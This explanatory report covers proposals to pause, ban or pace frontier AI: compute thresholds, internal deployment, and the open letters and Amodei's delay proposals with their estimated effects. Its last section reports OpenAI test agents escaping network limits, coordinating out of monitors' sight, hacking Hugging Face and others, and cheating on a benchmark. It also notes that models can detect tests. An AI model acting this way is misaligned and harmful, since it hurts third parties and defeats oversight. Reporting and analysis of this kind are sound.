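# Calls to pause or restrict advanced AI: who should decide, and whether access should be limited

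## Where AI can be restricted: chips, training, release and use

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, AI company employees and some company heads have publicly called for limits on the most capable AI systems. Some want a pause, a ban or only a slower pace, while others would let the work continue but keep the resulting systems from general use. Governments at first responded mainly with reporting and safety rules for developers. In 2026 the United States went further and briefly barred foreign nationals from using two models, and their developer withdrew both for everyone. The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and operate a computer, unlike a specialized system such as a chess engine.

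Five American developers have the most resources for building such models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. They develop models in stages, and anyone who wants to restrict AI has to choose which stage to act on.

### Chips and data centres

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of simple numerical units arranged in layers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. Large models have billions of weights or more, so training takes so much arithmetic that developers use specialised chips linked together in data centres. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips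 for weeks or months. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

This computing power is known as compute, and it is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training runs are measured by their total number of operations, and clusters of chips by how many they can perform per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures that often come up in regulatory proposals, 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) for a training run. At full capacity, a cluster of that speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

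Chips are the earliest point at which a government can step in. The US Commerce Department restricts foreign sales of the best chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier training, would go much further. Their proposals include caps on chip production, identity checks on buyers, a global register that tracks each chip from factory to data centre, and hardware that stops working past a set amount of computation. They concede that several of the hardware devices are not ready for use.

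All of this assumes that frontier training needs large clusters, which inspectors can find. Newer algorithms could let a developer spread one run across many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this possibility and proposes compulsory registration for any cluster above a set speed or memory size, with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowers to catch those who do not register. An agreement among only the best-resourced frontier developers would probably leave most AI chips uncovered, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A rule covering all AI chips would also apply to many owners who do not train frontier models.

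### Training runs

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines that model. An important method in this phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. He was considering a possible limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well the base model compresses text. That measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not account for anything post-training adds.

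Developers also do much of their work on alignment during post-training. A model is aligned to the extent that it tends to use its capabilities in line with human intentions and values. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the general problem of aligning models as unsolved.

Governments that regulate training have mostly set thresholds by the number of computing operations it uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives closer scrutiny to anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces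 the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can revise the EU threshold without a full vote of parliament.

Counting operations is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before the run begins, when there is no model yet to test. But compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Better algorithms need less arithmetic for the same result, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capability from below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. The last happens after training, during inference, when the finished model is run. None of the threshold regimes the paper surveyed attaches any duty to inference.

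Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models would not have exceeded the old American reporting threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

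A developer can also hold back voluntarily. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

### Testing and internal use

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Developers test the model before deciding on release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework under which certain dangerous capabilities trigger tighter security and stricter controls on deployment. At this stage, each company is assessing its own model. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes models that can distinguish a test from real use, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

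Meanwhile the company can use the model itself, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say this deserves separate attention because companies often run internal versions that comply with any request and lack the filters customers meet. Companies may also let these versions read private code, change experimental software and launch new training runs. A restriction could limit those permissions, require records of what the model does, or require the company to report it to a regulator. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies disclose the model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and how they govern it.

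The internal use that worries people most is AI research itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. In its complete form, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system would design and develop its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable, though its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as in 2021–2025.

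It is harder to establish how much faster the research itself goes. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had gained about two years' progress in one. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) regards the whole concept as speculative and notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm or dismiss the estimate.

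Calls to restrict advanced AI reflect a fear that its development will lead to superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. The feared consequence is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this would require AI systems to have both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people to have deployed them where they have the opportunity. Limits on training address capability, alignment research addresses propensity, and rules on access and permissions reduce the opportunity.

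The report, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. But in November 2026, Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, described unreleased models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The sources spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot examine the models, so their account is more a reason for concern than a measurement.

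### Release and use

Most frontier companies release a model by letting customers send requests to it over the internet. The weights stay on servers that the company owns or rents, so it can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, fix a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. It can also limit release to selected users. A government could require companies to get its approval before releasing a model, or order them to withdraw one already in use.

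With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this lets researchers and firms without hundreds of millions of dollars build on a strong model, adapt it to a minority language, or keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer cannot take the weights back. A malicious user can train away the safeguards, and websites that host the model can delete their own copies but not the ones people have already downloaded. Any restriction on the model therefore has to come before publication.

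Much of the law that applies to the use of AI is older than the technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in AI as in any other trade. Regulators can also limit what a system may do in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a power grid, without restricting the model elsewhere.

### Why the stage matters

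A law that forbids companies to release a frontier model until an agency approves it would still let a company train the model, never apply for approval, and use it to work on the company's own software and design the next model. Kwon and Casper found a similar gap in a 2025 US federal bill whose enforcement provisions apply only to systems released outside the company. State laws in California and New York address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those that serve only scientific research and development.

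The gap matters because Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills reports a debate at both developers over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

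Suppose instead that a government bans all new training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies could still sell their existing models, connect them to new tools and give them more computing time per answer, which, together with post-training, has been a growing source of improvement. Other developers could still copy some of these models' abilities by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions cases that needed as few as 1,000 examples. The ban might well slow the arrival of stronger models, but it would do nothing about fraud or cyberattacks that use existing ones.

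### Who presses, who checks and who decides

Much of the public pressure for restrictions comes from non-profit groups such as PauseAI. Another, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 open letter for a pause and a 2025 statement for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence warning in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

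Checking AI models is a smaller field. The US Commerce Department has a testing centre for them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR does similar work outside government, though Salvaggio notes its close ties to the industry it monitors. Both depend heavily on what companies let them see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and announces a plan to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of the company's internal risk assessors.

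The debate is about whether to restrict frontier AI, at which stage, and who should decide. Whether to restrict it at all depends on how likely the feared outcomes are, what would be lost by delay, and whether rivals would hold back too. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to restrict chips, training, release or use, since a limit on chips burdens different people than a limit on release does. Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, including what to train, what to keep for internal use and how much of the evidence anyone else may read.

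## What the calls ask for: a pause, a ban or a slower pace

The people who signed public warnings about AI wanted different things, and some wanted no restriction at all, though news coverage tends to treat every warning as a call to "pause" AI. A pause halts a defined activity, such as training larger models, for a set time or until some condition holds. A ban has no end date, although its supporters may name conditions for lifting it. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in capabilities without stopping them.

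The labels "pause", "ban" and "slower pace" don't reliably show how strict a proposal is. A pause can last longer than a ban if the condition for ending it is hard to meet, and a ban on something nobody has built may not restrict any company's current work. It is more useful to ask which activity a proposal restricts, who must comply, what triggers the restriction, how long it lasts and what ends it.

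### The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Companies could go on selling and improving their existing models. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

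More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", which is hard to judge before a model exists. It also set a minimum length for the pause but no test for resuming, so the six months could have passed with the protocols unfinished.

No leading developer stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, but it kept extending GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July. Within a year of the letter, Google and Anthropic had released models that competed with GPT-4, and no government had imposed a moratorium.

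Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter and still considers the idea premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, so trying to solve alignment by studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The letter proposed developing audit rules and regulators, which takes time and does not require a deceptive model to study. His objection is therefore stronger against a pause for alignment research than against a pause for building institutions.

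Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction warning of 30 May 2023. It called for making the risk a global priority, but it was not binding and proposed no restrictions or other policies. Someone could sign it while hoping for a worldwide ban, or while believing that the safest course was for their own careful company to build advanced AI first. So although the signatures are good evidence that senior people took the danger seriously, they are no evidence of support for a pause.

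### PauseAI and the call to ban superintelligence

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the spring of 2023, has a far more detailed programme than the March letter. The group wants a treaty and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve large training runs and deployments. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee the systems' safety. PauseAI counts a system as more powerful if it has over a trillion weights, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or looks likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

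PauseAI's proposed pause would last until there was strong scientific consensus, and proof, that researchers had solved alignment. PauseAI accepts that the problem may be insoluble, in which case it would never allow training beyond GPT-4's level. Developers passed that level long ago, so a treaty that set the limit there would stop the main work of every frontier company as soon as it took effect.

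The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The prohibition would not cover existing models, which are not superintelligent, so companies could continue to sell them and, on a narrow reading, to improve them.

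How much further they could go depends on what "developing" means. If the intention counts, several companies would already be breaking the rule, because they have publicly named superintelligence as their goal. If only the result counts, a developer might not find out that it had broken the rule until training was over and the dangerous system already existed. Lawmakers would need a limit they could enforce earlier, such as a compute threshold or a restriction on AI systems doing AI research, and the statement does not propose one.

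### Could anyone show that the conditions had been satisfied?

The October statement leaves open which scientists count, how many must agree, which public must consent and who would announce that both conditions hold.

Scientific consensus is the harder condition to establish, because researchers would have to agree that a system nobody has built will be safe, based on evidence from weaker ones. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* says developers can test whether a model behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Experts also disagree widely at the moment. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, describes a dispute between experts who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation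 at 2–20% and experts who put it above 90%. Broad agreement on safety would require most of the second group to change their minds.

Scientists have previously lifted a moratorium they had imposed on themselves. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year agreed on conditions for resuming, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The biologists never reached unanimity and did not need it, because they had a recognised meeting and a funding agency to turn majority opinion into rules. They could also contain the organisms and study them in small quantities. Developers cannot study superintelligence in small, harmless amounts, though experiments on current models may narrow the disagreement.

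Public buy-in would be easier to measure, by a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a series of polls, provided a government chose the method before knowing the result. But superintelligence built in one country would affect all the others, so one electorate's consent would do little to establish consent elsewhere. Support can also fall after a ban ends, and the statement does not provide for reimposing it.

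Both conditions could therefore work if a treaty or statute turned them into procedures, such as a vote by a standing panel of scientists, with a stated majority required, followed by a vote in each member country's legislature. Under the statement's wording, anyone who opposes lifting the ban could always say that consensus was not yet broad enough. Some supporters would be content with that because they think AI developers should bear the burden of proof. But legislators who vote for the ban expecting it to end should know that it might be permanent.

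### A request for brakes

"Pacing" became the preferred word in July 2026, when employees of the frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

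The AI workers wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". The statement does not say what would trigger a pause or how long it would last.

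That restraint is probably why so many senior people signed. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement had 1,224 signatories on the first day and 1,324 a few days later, when Willison published *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

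A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces compares the early signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The figures are rough, and employees who did not sign may have agreed with the statement or never seen it. Still, the signatories are a small and unusually senior minority of the workforce, and nearly half of them work at one company.

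The signatories also disagree about how they would use the ability to slow AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. People who want a ban, a pause or neither can all want the same monitoring tools first.

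Soares considered the wording much too soft. He objected to opening with AI's potential, as if the technology were a good thing that needed a little extra care. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean software that occasionally escapes a test, even if a signatory took it to mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the opposite objection. Semafor reported that he was surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom".

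### Amodei's plan to slow down

Six weeks later, in the September essay, Amodei went beyond asking for tools and wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, and he feared more capable systems would behave similarly.

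He was careful about the word. Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
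- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The essay doesn't specify how much the companies should slow down. According to the essay, gaining an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

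Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Musk also responded favourably, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington called the whole thing a hoax. Evaluator access was the only one of the three steps on which a rival made a specific promise, and the other endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed.

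*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

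The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Under the fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, a company could not further train or deploy a model that had reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. A company that failed to make those gains would in effect face a pause with no fixed end.

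He nevertheless rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely. This position is compatible with Anthropic's support in June for what Axios described as a globally coordinated pause mechanism, since a company can want the means to pause without wanting to use them yet.

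Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work from the start. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. According to Parekh, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, having already moved several dozen. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

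| Call | What it restricts | Who is bound | What triggers it | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Nothing further; immediate | At least six months | No test given |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Nobody | – | – | – |
| PauseAI's programme | Training general systems beyond GPT-4 | Developers in treaty countries | The treaty taking effect | Open-ended | Consensus and proof of safety |
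| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | Nothing further; immediate | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | A later decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Using a new model to improve later ones | Frontier companies | A significantly more capable model | 60–90 days at first | The calendar, unless an agency extends it |
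| Anthropic's own wait | The same use | Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days | The calendar |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next model | Anthropic | Its decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |

### How much time the waits would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait would add before nobody can stop recursive self-improvement. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate that point from the start of full recursive self-improvement. If nothing useful happens during each wait, Anthropic's rule adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 days with a 60-day wait and 540 with a 90-day wait.

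By this count, the law would add just about a year, the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two", and Anthropic's own rule would add less than three months. With 14-day waits, it would take 26 generations to gain a full year. Häggström's figure of six generations is a guess, and he thinks it may be far too high. If the true number is three, both delays would be half as long.

Work continues during the wait, however, because staff can still design experiments and use the previous model to help. The only loss is the extra work that the new model would have contributed. If research runs at speed *v* with the old model and speed *w* with the new one, a wait of *d* days delays the next generation by *d* × (1 − *v*/*w*) days. For example, if the new model would double the speed of research, 14 days with the old model achieve what the new one would have done in seven, so the delay is seven days.

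The table below gives the total over six generations, assuming for simplicity that every model brings the same proportional speed-up and that each generation takes longer to build than the wait lasts.

| Length of each wait | If no research happens during it | If the new model doubles research speed | If the new model makes research a quarter faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
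| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

The best argument for the design is that the wait slows progress most when each new model speeds up research the most, which is also when the feedback is most dangerous. Amodei compares the design to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

More elaborate models give results in the same range. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. They conclude that the proposals would not delay superintelligence by a year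 or two.

The AI Futures Project published its own estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland calls the uncertainty high, and his estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These results and Gould and Bostock's rest on the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. If that modelling overstates how much AI will speed up research, both sets of figures would be wrong.

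The wording of the rule could shorten the delay further. Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier". The delay starts after training, but developers save intermediate versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and a nearly finished one may be almost as useful as the final version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes closing this gap with a separate delay for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the delay ended. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because a method for finding faults in a model can help improve the next one.

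A larger problem is that Anthropic's wait applies only to Anthropic. The fastest developer determines when dangerous capabilities first appear. If OpenAI or another company is as advanced as Anthropic and does not wait, Anthropic's 14-day wait may change which company reaches those capabilities first, but not when. A legally required wait would at least delay every company it covered.

The pretraining delay looks small on this measure too. Lifland's group estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because if Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay puts almost half of it at risk, even though its researchers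 keep working for most of that time.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic had already planned. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause after such a public promise. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the original training schedule.

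### Too little, or already too much

Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85. He says the driver has to stop the car. He especially criticizes Amodei for recommending that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but refusing to do so alone. In his view, someone who may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

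Others want a halt for more strategic reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in November of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the halt to open negotiations with China. If those failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so even a law that achieved Amodei's extra year or two would fall well short.

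One of StanislavKrym's commenters, RogerDearnaley, offers the most developed defence of Amodei. If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when Anthropic develops advanced AI first and only 60% when a rival does, Anthropic's withdrawal would make things worse, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The reasoning holds if the gap between the two numbers is real and rivals would carry on regardless. Supporters of Häggström's position, called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, dispute the second assumption. They expect a leading company that shut down its own research to change what governments and competitors do. The percentages are also guesses, and a company has an obvious interest in believing that it is safer than its rivals.

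Counting days also leaves out how Anthropic uses them. Moving more than 100 researchers to safety work could matter more than any of the waits, if those people find problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Lifland considers the plan inadequate but still values the 14 days as practice, since a company that has learned to work around a short wait will find a longer one easier to adopt. The proposed agency could also lengthen the legal wait. Still, on the available estimates, the voluntary measures do not slow the frontier much by themselves. They are better understood as a trial of a method that would need legal force and a considerably longer wait to produce the extra year Amodei says he wants. Even then, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful operation can make the risks very small.

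Some people think it reckless to slow down at all. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best opportunity there will ever be to develop it. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and on huge, self-reinforcing investment. Improvements in chips would survive a pause, but frightened investors might not return for a very long time. A pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, as they did after earlier waves of enthusiasm.

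The argument has some force against an open-ended halt such as PauseAI's, which would leave companies paying for data centres they could not use for their main purpose. It is much weaker against pacing, because under the wait Amodei proposes, a company would still train and sell models and do research with its previous one. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and it is almost as consistent with Häggström's view, since shareholders may have concluded that the measures would barely slow the company down.

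## Whether delay is worth its cost

Many supporters of restraint want a much longer delay than Amodei's proposed waiting period would bring. Their central argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Safety work is falling behind capabilities.
3. Developers and governments would use a delay to catch up.
4. The reduction in risk would be worth more than the delay costs.

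An opponent of delay needs to refute only one of these claims. But a supporter does not have to show that catastrophe is likely, because a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the certain losses from waiting.

### Could advanced AI do catastrophic harm?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had tried to block the agents from accessing the internet and, for most tasks, from communicating with one another. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release took most of the actions in the incident.

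The agents reached the internet anyway and set up an improvised message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Then they looked for answers on other companies' computers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators and reported on their visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

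The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account on a service that OpenAI did not name. They gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unharmed.

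OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, but the team's leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed. Hugging Face eventually detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

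OpenAI then quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning. It called the incident a "warning shot". According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company concluded in its technical report that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

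The alignment failure was how far the agents would go to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

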